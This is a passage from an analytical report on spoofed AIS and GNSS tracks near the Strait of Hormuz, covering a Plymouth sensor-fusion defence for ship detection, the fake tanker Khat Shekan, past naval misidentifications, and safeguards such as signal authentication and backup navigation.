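
Researchers have paid little attention to attacks on fusion itself. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving road vehicles and found that only a few examined sensor fusion. In their own simulation, a coordinated attack on two sensors created a false object that the fusion system accepted. Road vehicles carry different sensors from ships and work at much shorter distances, so the simulation shows that fusion can fail but not how often it would fail at sea.

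### The Plymouth study

The most detailed maritime test comes from the University of Plymouth. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) found that coordinated deception of several sources could still fool a basic fusion system, then built a stronger one. Earlier camouflage, published in 2019, 2020 and 2024, targeted ship-recognition models that relied on a single source.

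The Plymouth group collected AIS, radar and camera data with an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024, and used the same vessel for demonstrations at sea. One model looks for ships in each source and gives each contact a confidence score from 0 to 1. The system then makes three checks: whether other sensors also detect the contact, whether the positions agree, and whether details such as the ship's size match. It adjusts the score as follows:

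final score = initial score + *d*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + *d*<sub>3</sub>*s*<sub>3</sub>

Here *s* is +1 if the contact passes a check and −1 if it fails, and *d* is the weight the developers give that check. The system then limits the result to between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a false contact starts at 0.7 and fails all three checks, each with a weight of 0.3. Its score would be −0.2, so the system sets it to 0. The operator still sees the contact, but with a low score.

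The researchers measured loss, the average squared difference between each contact's score and the correct score, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. They compared their system with the same models working separately.

| Test | Loss, separate models | Loss, Plymouth system | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% |
| Altered images affecting AIS and radar models | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% |
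| Misleading patches affecting the camera model | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% |

The system did better than the separate models in every test, including the one without an attack. It also beat the usual defence against patches, which is to retrain the camera model on examples of them. Retraining reduced the loss by only 22% and made the model slightly less accurate on real contacts.

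### What "up to 100%" hides

Walter and colleagues report reductions of up to 35% for multi-pronged image alterations and up to 100% for both patches and spoofing. The spoofing figure applies only to a single false contact. With three, the system still gave the false contacts an average score of 0.69, compared with 0.80 from the separate models. An operator would probably take either score seriously. The system may do worse with several false contacts because they seem to confirm one another.

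The 100% for patches is also easier to achieve than it sounds. The patches made the camera model detect objects that weren't there but didn't affect AIS or radar, so neither supported the false detections. The experiment didn't test patches that hide a real ship, so we can infer little about that danger from its result.

Ordinary JPEG compression did better than the Plymouth system on the altered images, with a reduction of about 61%. It blurs away some of the fine detail that such alterations depend on. But its results varied more, it can erase small or distant ships, and it does nothing against false AIS reports. The two defences could work together, but the researchers didn't test the combination.

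The 35% may be low because the sources were not fully separate. The system combined the AIS, radar and camera displays into one image for the three models, and this attack altered that image. Sensors that operate independently at sea can lose that independence if their data later pass through the same channel.

These percentages come from controlled experiments on recorded scenes, not live attacks at sea. The experiments used 100 scenes for the altered images and 100 for each number of false contacts. *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* reports earlier trials by the same group, in which several attacks worked on real vessels but their effects varied with the conditions.

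The system's effect on real contacts also needs checking. Without an attack, its average error fell, but its errors varied more than before, so some genuine ships may have received worse scores. A small boat without AIS that only the camera can see could fail the same checks as a false contact. For a vessel trying to avoid collisions, ignoring that boat could be worse than slowing down for one that doesn't exist.

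### From one ship to a whole sea

The Plymouth system helps a remote operator understand what is around one vessel. Its sensors observe the same nearby water at almost the same moment, so if AIS reports a tanker well within radar range and the radar shows nothing, something is probably wrong. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a survey of such systems, covers combinations of ordinary cameras with infrared cameras, radar, laser sensors and AIS, all of which can monitor the surrounding water continuously.

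Coast guards watching a whole sea rarely have that advantage. Satellite images come only at intervals, so a missing detection is often normal, and marking down every unconfirmed contact would penalize many honest ships. The Plymouth percentages therefore can't be applied to the satellite systems described earlier.

Wide-area surveillance has time to check a deception that lasts for weeks, as the *Tivy Gold*'s did. A short one, like the USS *Roosevelt*'s apparent entry into Russian waters, may end before any satellite can check it.

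## How a false track could lead to an armed clash

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows because one side misread an act, though neither side meant it to grow. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, developed the idea in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), a book about how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union might turn nuclear. NATO might attack air defences or hunt submarines for ordinary military reasons, and Soviet leaders might mistake this for the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear weapons. Posen thought such misreadings likely because measures that make one side safer often threaten the other, military organisations tend to prefer attacking, and commanders in a war have poor information.

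James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear weapons, returned to these reasons in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2022). He argued, from theory rather than from cases, that AI could make misreadings more likely by leaving less time for decisions and helping false information spread. Both writers were concerned with nuclear war, but the same kind of misreading could turn a dispute over a tanker into an exchange of fire.

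A mistaken shot is only an accident unless the other side retaliates. Someone who fakes a track for a nonexistent ship may want a fight, but the escalation is still inadvertent if the two sides that fight did not want one. Strategists call it a "catalytic" war when a third party provokes two others into fighting.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that a false track could start a clash in a strait runs as follows:

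1. False tracks reach people who can order a response.
2. Automated systems pass these tracks on, or make them look more credible.
3. In a strait, people act before they have checked.
4. The other side takes the action as hostile and answers with force.

Chatham House's *Conflict in the Strait of Hormuz is spilling into the Indian Ocean* (2026) makes a similar argument, though not about software. Written two weeks into the war with Iran, it warns that jamming, dark vessels and false flags make navies more likely to misinterpret what merchant ships are doing. It adds that even minor incidents could escalate quickly with several navies operating close to each other. This was a forecast, and the paper gives no example of a navy making that mistake.

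All four premises have to hold for the same track. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each one holds one time in ten when those before it do. One false track in 10,000 would then draw an armed response. The Gulf had more than 600 interference events in a single day in March 2026, and at that rate it would reach 10,000 in about 17 days. This calculation overstates the danger, because most of those events involved merchant ships whose false positions threatened nobody. Only the few tracks that look like an attack or a breach matter here, and the published counts don't separate them from the rest.

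### The *Khat Shekan*

On 22 November 2026 a vessel appeared on MarineTraffic and some other tracking sites under the name *Khat Shekan*, Persian for "Line Breaker". Its reports described a loaded Iranian supertanker leaving the Persian Gulf for Zhoushan in China. By the next day its track had passed the American forces blockading Iran's ports. According to gCaptain, that would have been the first breach since the United States reimposed the blockade in July.

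Doubts about the ship were public before the supposed breach. Euronews' *Tracking site says Iranian tanker reportedly sailing through Strait of Hormuz* (2026), published on the morning of 22 November, reported a tracking site's conclusion that the ship didn't exist. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) dates the first signal to around 21 November and reports that the conclusion followed within hours.

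The ship had no IMO number, and a search for its MMSI in IMO's database found nothing. It had no voyages before that weekend and was missing from several other tracking services, including Kpler and Starboard Maritime Intelligence. TankerTrackers.com found that its call sign belonged to the *Stolt Bobcat*, a chemical tanker that was in Tarragona, Spain, at the time.

TankerTrackers also pointed out that the ship would have had to reach Nigeria within hours to meet its stated arrival time. This is weaker evidence, because the destination field apparently read "OIL TERMINAL", which a person or software had matched to a terminal in Nigeria, possibly by mistake.

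For a supertanker, the missing IMO number, the borrowed call sign and the lack of any history are together strong evidence that the ship was invented. FleetLeaks also reports that satellite images showed no such vessel and cites gCaptain as one of its sources, but gCaptain's story of 23 November mentions no images.

Nobody has established who sent the false reports. In a Bloomberg story carried by gCaptain, analysts said Iran might be showing how much it could still complicate the oil trade. The name would fit an Iranian taunt, but someone else could have chosen it to make the track look Iranian.

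The false ship appeared at a tense moment. The day before, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said Iran would take "whatever measures are necessary" to break the blockade. Iran's Fars news agency had published an article proposing that several ships leave the Gulf together and warning of attacks on the region's energy infrastructure if the United States tried to stop them. Satellite images showed real tankers gathering near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, according to *Trump Threatens To Sink Ships That Attempt To Break US Naval Blockade* (DeCamp, 2026).

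President Donald Trump told a Fox News reporter that vessels trying to get through the blockade would be "at the bottom of the sea". DeCamp reports that he was answering a question about Iran testing the blockade, and the quoted remarks don't mention the *Khat Shekan*. FleetLeaks places the threat beside the false signal, which makes it look like a reaction to that signal, but the threat is evidence only of how Trump might have responded to a real breach.

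None of these accounts mentions any force responding to the *Khat Shekan*, though a drone or patrol aircraft may have gone to look unannounced. On 26 November American aircraft fired on the Palau-flagged *Pacific Archer*, disabling its propulsion without hurting the crew. The ship was real and had left the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, according to Al-Monitor's *US disables ship trying to leave Iran* (2026).

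### Do commanders see false tracks and believe them?

The *Khat Shekan*'s track reached journalists and oil analysts within a day. Mark Douglas, an analyst at Starboard, called attempts to complicate monitoring "an unwelcome addition to an already dangerous situation". It is not known whether any American commander took the track seriously, even briefly.

Navies have better sources than a public map. *What to know about 'ship spoofing' by Iran-linked vessel* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in April that ABC News was tracking 16 American warships in the region, and that officials expected to use surveillance aircraft and drones to enforce the blockade. A navy also has to find a ship before it can board or disable it, and radar can't detect a ship that doesn't exist. A track like the *Khat Shekan*'s is therefore unlikely to draw fire directly. It could still send a patrol towards another country's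 forces, or lead the patrol to mistake a real ship nearby for the one on the map.

Real ships under false identities are more of a danger, and in one case American forces still had the wrong name for a ship after firing on it. On 24 July 2026, they fired on a tanker in the Gulf of Oman. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, identified it as the *Lavine*. But AIS data put the *Lavine* in the South China Sea, and TankerTrackers identified the damaged ship as the *Disha*, a tanker that had been under sanctions for two years, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Marines Board Tanker Linked to Houthi Rebels* (2026).

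The cause of the mix-up isn't clear. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Strike Another Iran-Linked Tanker in Strait of Hormuz*, written before the correction, suggests mistaken identity, a falsified name or manipulated AIS. But the name probably didn't cause the strike. CENTCOM said the ship had tried to cross the blockade line several times and ignored warnings, which would have been CENTCOM's reason for firing on either tanker.

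A wrong name could matter more if it hid the nationality of the people aboard. The *Disha* had an Indian crew, which an Indian seafarers' union put at 28 people. The union accused the attackers of aiming at the living quarters, while CENTCOM said it had hit the engine room. Nobody was injured.

False tracks can also influence public opinion, even if they convince no officers. Westbrook (2023), in *Radiofrequency Interference Strategies Targeting Marine Navigation Systems*, reviewed reports of interference in the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Strait of Hormuz and identified five strategies it could serve. One was to make a navy look more provocative than it is, as the false warship tracks of 2021 did, whoever made them. A government under public pressure might then respond to an intrusion that never happened, or use it as an excuse for something it already wanted to do. The study is about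 motives and possible consequences, so it doesn't show how often this strategy works.

### What software adds

Software can make a false track more credible by treating it like every other track. On a tracking site, an invented tanker gets a name, a symbol and a page of details, just like a real one. An alert for ships that cross a chosen line would have gone off for the *Khat Shekan*. A commander who receives such an alert without the evidence behind it sees a breach of the blockade and may not know that AIS is the only source.

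Better detection software would also prevent some of the mistakes that people fear could lead to escalation. The most telling facts about the *Khat Shekan* were that it had no IMO number and no history, and a computer can check for both in seconds. The ship appeared on some platforms but not on others, although it isn't clear whether the others had filtered it out or never received the signal.

Whether software reduces the overall risk of a clash depends partly on which of its abilities improve. Finding more possible threats gives people more to check, while identifying ships more reliably gives them less. Faster alerts can leave more time for checking, but they can also make someone feel obliged to act sooner. No published figures compare the errors that automated systems cause at sea with those they prevent, so there is little basis for claiming that the software raises or lowers the risk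 overall.

### Acting before checking

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles.

The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them, and one had associated it with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack may have distorted how the crew read the data. The ship sent radio warnings, but most were on a military frequency that the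 airliner could not receive.

Some later analysts offer a more mechanical explanation for the reports of a descent. The ships' shared data network had given the airliner a new track number, and its old number had passed to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have got an accurate altitude for the American aircraft instead of the airliner's. If so, the problem resembled a reused MMSI, and more accurate sensors would not have fixed it.

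In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornet jets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The Houthis had been firing drones and missiles at the American ships that night, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The cruiser's equipment was failing, and the people on duty didn't know it. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile hit it, and a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

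TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found several faults at once:

- Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), the system that recognises friendly aircraft by their coded replies, was failing intermittently. It sometimes showed old data or failed to match its data with another of the ship's systems.
- Link 16, the network that ships and jets use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks.
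- The *Gettysburg* had reduced its own radar coverage while its helicopter landed.
- A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

The crew should have been able to check these sources against one another, but all of them were degraded on the same night. The crew was also wrong about how well the sources were working. Marine Corps Times (2025) reports that Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening, and that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. As far as these accounts show, the software did not label anything hostile on its own. The two jets were tagged "unknown", and people judged them to be hostile.

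After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer running the watch didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it. Investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, who had lost track of what was happening and whose team couldn't help him work it out.

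U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Training was clearly a problem, since the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. But this official summary leaves out the faulty equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident fixing faults in Aegis. A working IFF system would have identified the jets, so better detection could also have prevented this error.

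The two cases support only the claim that trained crews sometimes fire before checking properly, even when the correct information is available. Neither case involved AIS or deliberately faked tracks, and both crews thought an aircraft or missile was about to hit them.

A navy has much more time to deal with a tanker. CENTCOM reports that American forces warned the tanker *Lexie* repeatedly over 24 hours in June 2026 before an aircraft fired a missile into its engine room. By 11 June they had disabled nine ships and turned back 135 that complied, according to AFP's *US military says it struck tanker violating Iran port blockade* (2026), so they disabled about one in 16 of these ships. These figures come from the US military itself, but they fit a procedure that begins with radio calls and leaves time to look at the ship.

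The difference can be put as a rule of thumb. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real threat, *F* the cost of attacking if it isn't, and *M* the cost of ignoring it if it is. If the only choices are to attack or do nothing, attacking has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

A crew that considers a missile hit nine times as bad as shooting down an innocent aircraft would fire at anything with more than a 10% chance of being a missile, so most of its targets could be innocent. With a slow tanker, the crew can instead wait and look at little risk, because the ship will still be within reach an hour later. A false track is therefore most dangerous when it seems to show something that could do harm within minutes.

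### Dismissing a real threat

A crew that waits until it is certain of a threat may respond too late. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. No one had deceived the crew. They knew the jet was there but didn't expect it to attack, since Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States. The memory of the attack may have made American crews in the Gulf readier to shoot by the time the *Vincennes* fired 14 months later.

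False tracks give analysts another reason to dismiss a real threat. After the *Khat Shekan*, an analyst who saw an unknown tanker crossing the blockade line could reasonably suspect another fake. Yet Iranian commentators were openly proposing a real convoy, and some ships that carry Iranian oil use false identities, so a real breach might look much like the fake one. In the rule above, a run of fakes lowers *p*, which is correct on average but makes a real breach easier to miss.

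The *Pacific Archer* didn't get through, which suggests that American forces were still watching for real ships. But missing a tanker during a blockade mainly gives Iran some oil revenue, while a warship that dismisses an explosive boat as a fishing craft could be lost.

Unreliable tracking also makes it easier for governments to deny reported ship movements. In The Maritime Executive's *CENTCOM Denies Iran's Gulf Breakout Claims Saying Danger is Verbal Threats*, Iran claims that ships have broken out of the Gulf and CENTCOM denies it. Hutchinson reports that in April, CENTCOM said no ship had broken through the blockade, while tracking firms saw the sanctioned tanker *Alicia* enter the Gulf. Both accounts could be right, because the blockade covered ships using Iranian ports, and crossing the strait doesn't prove a tanker was going to one. An outsider with only AIS data would struggle to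 settle either dispute.

### Does the other side answer?

Plenty of evidence shows that the United States and Iran answer force with force. MarineLink's *Trump Threatens to Attack Iran, Claims Oil Has Been Transported Through Hormuz* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump announced strikes on Iran in response to the downing of an American Apache helicopter in the strait. By September each side was striking in reply to the other's last attack. But FleetLeaks' *Trump Tests Claims of Strait Control Amid Ongoing Tit-for-Ta* (2026) attributes the renewed fighting to a dispute over who controls the strait. Both governments knew what they were fighting about, so correcting a tracking map would not have settled the dispute.

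Several serious mistakes did not lead to a wider war:

- Iraq apologised for the attack on the *Stark*, and the United States did not retaliate.
- Iran called the destruction of flight 655 deliberate, but about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.
- In January 2016 two American patrol boats strayed about 50 miles off their route and into Iranian waters near Farsi Island. Westbrook notes speculation that Iran had spoofed their navigation, while the official American explanation was a navigational error. Iran released the ten sailors the next day.
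- An American strike on a tanker in June 2026 killed three Indian crew members, and India lodged a diplomatic protest.

These cases support the objection that escalation is usually a political choice, but they aren't a fair sample, because each government had reasons for restraint. In 1988 Iran was exhausted by eight years of war, and the 2016 incident happened in the same week that Iran's nuclear agreement with world powers was due to take effect. India had no reason to go to war with the United States over a tanker. A government looking for a reason to fight might have treated the same mistake differently.

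The war in the Gulf is also a poor test of the argument. When two sides are already exchanging missiles, one mistaken strike on a ship changes little, and it would be hard to tell which later attack responded to it. A false track could do more harm during a truce, or in a sea such as the Baltic, where rival navies watch each other in peacetime. It could also bring in another country. Chatham House gives the example of an American seizure that provokes Chinese naval escorts because the ship has links to China.

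None of the incidents described here is known to have begun with an automated alert about a false AIS track. Outsiders would find such a case hard to recognise, because navies seldom publish what first drew their attention to a ship. The *Gettysburg* investigation took almost a year to appear, and the Navy blacked out many of its conclusions. That mistake involved only the Navy's own forces, and a navy that had fired on another country's ship would have more reason to keep the details secret.

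## Technical and shipboard safeguards

Safeguards can act on the satellite signal or the ship's broadcast, on the bridge, or in the software analysts use on shore. In February 2026, 78 specialists from 24 countries met in Edinburgh and concluded that more resilient navigation and radio technologies were already available, according to IALA's *Report on the Workshop on future radionavigation and radiocommunication systems* (2026). IALA is the international organisation for lighthouses, buoys and other aids to navigation. Few of these technologies are standard equipment on merchant ships, and each protects against only some kinds of false information.

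### Authenticating satellite signals

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered a free authentication service called OSNMA since 24 July 2025. The system adds a digital signature to its public signal. Compatible receivers use this signature to check that the navigation data came from Galileo and that nobody altered them, which makes it easier to detect GNSS spoofing that uses counterfeit data.

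A receiver needs more than data to compute its position, though. It also measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive, and turns that time into a distance:

distance = speed of light × (time of arrival − time of transmission)

OSNMA, Galileo's service for authenticating navigation messages, verifies the data a satellite sends but not the signal's travel time, which receivers use to calculate distance. If the measured travel time from one satellite is wrong by a millionth of a second, the distance is wrong by about 300 metres, even if the whole message is genuine. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) therefore doesn't guarantee that a computed position is authentic. It also restricts the service to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement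 it. Much of the protection depends on how manufacturers design their receivers, which the EU has no current plans to certify.

OSNMA doesn't protect against jamming. A receiver that rejects counterfeit data may be left with no position, but that is usually safer than a false position because the crew can see that something is wrong.

Uptake of OSNMA has been faster on land than at sea. All trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph (a device that records driving time) with OSNMA. At sea, Romania is among the first countries to require authenticated Galileo positions on new patrol vessels, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

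A second service would authenticate the distance measurement as well. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that internal testing began on 3 December 2025. In July 2026, the centre still described the service as a future development. Galileo's most strongly protected service is separate from both and open only to government users, so it could help a coast guard vessel but not a tanker.

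### Signing ships' broadcasts

Researchers at the General Lighthouse Authorities of the UK and Ireland have shown that AIS messages can carry proof of who sent them. Their paper, *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026), describes a live trial in September 2024. The sender signs each message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature also covers the time of sending, so an old message that is recorded and rebroadcast fails the check.

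The signature is 512 bits long, about three times as long as the content of an AIS position report. The researchers therefore sent it separately over the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), which includes AIS and adds channels with more capacity. In earlier trials they had sent signatures over AIS, but this loaded the channels so heavily that it was practical for only a small share of messages. They calculate that VDES has enough capacity to authenticate every message.

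The trial used a virtual buoy, a navigation mark that appears on electronic charts but doesn't exist in the water. A test receiver aboard a ship verified the signature on the genuine message and rejected a forged message. The ship's ordinary equipment displayed the genuine buoy, but it also accepted the forgery because it couldn't read the signature. Signing therefore works alongside older equipment but doesn't protect the people who use that equipment.

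Virtual buoys are a sensible place to start signing messages, because a crew can't check them by eye or radar. Signing every ship's messages would be much harder, since someone would have to issue and manage keys for the whole fleet. IALA published a guideline on VDES authentication in June 2025.

MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* describes the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) as an alternative to AIS that adds authentication. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted rules and performance standards for VDES in May 2026 (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*, 2026), and the rules take effect on 1 January 2028. Carrying the equipment remains voluntary (DNV, *IMO MSC 111*), so ships can keep using unsigned AIS after that date.

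Slow adoption would limit the benefit even for ships that do sign their messages. If only 5% of ships signed, a receiver that rejected unsigned messages would discard almost all legitimate ones. A missing signature becomes suspicious only once most ships of that kind sign their messages.

### Why an authenticated message can be false

A digital signature shows that the holder of a key sent a message and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the contents are true. If GNSS spoofing gives a ship a false position, the ship will sign and broadcast that position. A crew that falsifies its own position can also sign the false report.

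| False picture | Authenticated satellite data | Signed AIS messages |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | No help | No help |
| GNSS spoofing | Detects counterfeit data, but not false timing | No help |
| Crew falsifies its position | No help | Links the report to the ship, but doesn't expose the false position |
| Borrowed identity | No help | Exposes it if the ship lacks the right key |
| Invented ship | No help | Exposes it once real ships normally sign |
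| Ship not broadcasting | No help | No help |

Signatures would be most useful against false identities. Whoever invented the *Khat Shekan* used the call sign of the *Stolt Bobcat*, but would not have had that ship's key. Protection against zombie ships would depend on registries cancelling the keys of scrapped ships. Tracking sites would also have to check signatures themselves, because some false tracks seem to have entered the data on shore without any radio broadcast.

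A valid signature on reports from a tanker like the *Skipper* would rule out an outsider inventing them, but it would not settle the harder question of whether the operators falsified the position or someone else spoofed the receiver.

### Backup positioning

The RNT Foundation, an American group that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, argues that ships urgently need better protection. Its *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026) states that interference has already caused or been a big factor in groundings, collisions and fires. Public evidence about individual accidents is weaker than this claim implies, but a crew that loses satellite navigation in a busy strait clearly needs another way to find its position.

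A second GPS receiver is not enough to protect a ship from spoofing, because the same counterfeit signals can mislead both receivers. BIMCO's *Safe Management of Vessel Transit through the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), guidance from a large shipping association, lists several receivers showing the same wrong position as a sign of spoofing. It also suggests that owners consider controlled reception pattern antennas, which can reduce their sensitivity in the direction of an interfering signal. These antennas resist jamming and spoofing, but they don't provide an independent source of position.

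Inertial navigation does, at least for a while. An inertial system measures a ship's acceleration and rotation and uses them to calculate how far it has moved from a known starting point. Outsiders can't jam it because it needs no radio signals, but its errors build up. Over the first few minutes, a constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of roughly

½ × *a* × *t*²

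where *t* is the time since the last correct position. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the position would be off by about 45 metres after five minutes and 180 metres after ten. Better instruments drift more slowly. But if the system regularly corrects itself with satellite positions, a spoofed position can corrupt it as well.

Dead reckoning, a simpler method, uses the ship's compass and speed log. Its position estimate also drifts, because a log that measures speed through the water doesn't register the current. An unnoticed current of one knot would move the ship about 185 metres in six minutes, the longest interval that BIMCO recommends between position checks.

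R-Mode, a ground-based radio system that works independently of GNSS, could provide positions without this drift. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 13th session* proposed performance standards for ships' R-Mode receivers, and an IMO sub-committee advanced draft standards in June 2026. World Ports' *IMO panel moves digital navigation rules closer to approval* reports that the drafts would go to the Maritime Safety Committee in December. Even with standards, R-Mode can help in a strait only if the states around it operate transmitters.

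In The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, electrical engineer Zak Kassas argues that ships may eventually be able to use signals from communications satellites such as Starlink as a backup to GPS, even without the satellite operator's involvement. The title overstates the technology's readiness, since Kassas says laboratories are still developing it.

These backups help the crew directly, but they help a distant analyst only if the ship's AIS broadcasts the backup position instead of the satellite one. They also don't prevent a crew from deliberately deceiving others.

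### Guidance to crews in Hormuz

BIMCO's May 2026 guidance tells crews to plan as if satellite navigation will be unavailable or unreliable for the whole transit. Before entering the strait, they should practise responding to a loss of signal and choose landmarks for fixing their position by radar. During the transit, the guidance tells them to compare the satellite position with radar, compass, speed log and water depth. It also advises them to delay entry if more than 60 ships are visible on AIS or radar within 12 nautical miles.

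The guidance also warns that attackers have placed false AIS targets near ships' intended routes to make them change course or speed. It gives no dates or examples, so it's hard to know how common this is. It advises putting visual and radar observation first and not basing collision avoidance on AIS alone. This should expose most false ships, since they produce no radar echo. But radar can miss small wooden boats, so it's still worth checking with binoculars when a target has no echo.

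These precautions require enough crew, and BIMCO acknowledges that some ships in the area have small crews with little spare capacity. It recommends an extra officer where practicable and a dedicated lookout or radar plotter. Its guidance is inconsistent about relieving the captain. The main text suggests periodic relief by another senior officer, but a checklist at the end allows relief only in exceptional circumstances. A captain who follows the checklist on a long transit may be exhausted by the time the navigation fails.

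Following the guidance can make an honest ship look suspicious. A crew that suspects spoofing should disconnect its AIS from satellite positioning, so the ship may stop reporting a valid position. According to the guidance, broadcasting AIS may also help attackers find a ship, and the captain makes the final decision on whether to keep it on. A ship that switches AIS off should report its position every two hours to UKMTO and the US Navy's shipping liaison office. Those offices then know roughly where it is, but a commercial tracking company sees only that it has stopped transmitting. Even the offices' information is soon out of date, because a ship at 12 knots covers 24 nautical miles between reports.

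The guidance is voluntary, and BIMCO gives no figures on how many crews follow it. Other organisations have issued similar advice, including IRClass, an Indian body that sets and checks technical standards for ships, which published *Guidance on Risks Associated with GNSS Spoofing and GNSS Jamming* (2026).

### Warnings and the 2025 joint statement

JMIC and UKMTO warn merchant ships about interference. On 12 November, for example, JMIC reported an increase in the Gulf. A warning gives crews time to prepare and analysts a reason to distrust strange tracks in the area, but it can't show which positions are false.

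Advice about AIS has also changed with the threat. Dryad Global's *Heightened Risk of GPS/AIS Interference in the Gulf of Oman* (2026), a security firm's warning from the week before the war, linked interference to Iranian military exercises. It also cited a US government advisory of 9 February recommending that American-flagged ships keep AIS on unless the Navy told them otherwise. By the summer, tankers such as the *Kiku* were switching AIS off under American escort. Software that treated a missing AIS signal as equally suspicious in February and July would have misjudged many of these tankers.

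Governments could also reduce interference at its source. On 17 March 2025 the heads of the UN agencies for civil aviation (ICAO), shipping (IMO) and telecommunications (ITU) issued a joint statement calling for the protection of satellite navigation. ICAO's *Aviation, maritime and telecoms agencies raise alarm over increase in jamming* (2025) reports their "grave concern". ITU's rules already prohibited false or misleading signals, so the agencies were mainly asking states to follow rules they had already agreed to.

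The results have been mixed. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* records decisions by the board that considers such disputes. Later in 2025, the board noted that interference had persisted despite the statement. The Baltic states and Finland complained about signals from Russia, and the board said Russia was causing them deliberately to protect its infrastructure. The board strongly urged Russia to stop, and did so again in 2026, when Latvia had still received no reply to its reports. None of the recorded decisions imposes a penalty.

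Israel was more cooperative. After talks with Jordan and Egypt in July 2025, it promised to transmit only during an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By the board's last meeting of 2025, nobody had reported a new complaint. This suggests negotiation can help, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that interference stopped. *SeaSpoofFinder* was still flagging false positions around Haifa that winter, and the war with Iran began soon afterwards.

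### Designing alerts for unreliable data

Some interference will continue whatever governments agree, so detection software has to work with data that may be false. Several design choices would make its alerts less misleading. Some are already partly in use, while others are still research ideas or follow from the errors described earlier.

The first safeguard is to show where each track came from and how old it is. Global Fishing Watch shows users a small picture of each ship its optical system detects. An alert about the *Khat Shekan* could have shown that AIS was the only source and that the track was new. AIS reports can indicate that a position comes from dead reckoning instead of a satellite fix, which an analyst would want to know. Ideally, the display would also warn when two sources share a weakness, such as dependence on the same GPS position.

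Marking areas of known interference would give analysts context that a single ship's track lacks. Kpler reported filtering out false crossings of Hormuz in March 2026. The methods for comparing many ships could be used to map affected areas, but the map would lag behind events and could miss brief ones, like the California outage. An area could also be unmarked because the interference there is new or because it has too few ships for the methods to work.

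Software should also report how uncertain it is, as EMSA's service does with confidence levels and the Plymouth researchers' experimental system does with scores. Such a number is useful only if it matches actual results, meaning that about 70% of contacts scored at 70% turn out to be real. Developers would have to check this separately for periods of interference.

When the evidence is too weak, software can decline to classify a ship. Let *q* be the probability that its best explanation is right, *W* the cost of a wrong label and *C* the cost of asking a person to investigate. Declining is the cheaper choice when

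(1 − *q*) × *W* > *C*

If a wrong accusation is 20 times as bad as an investigation, the software should decline to accuse whenever it is less than 95% sure. EMSA's term "uncorrelated vessel" follows a similar principle, since it describes a failed match without implying that anyone is hiding.

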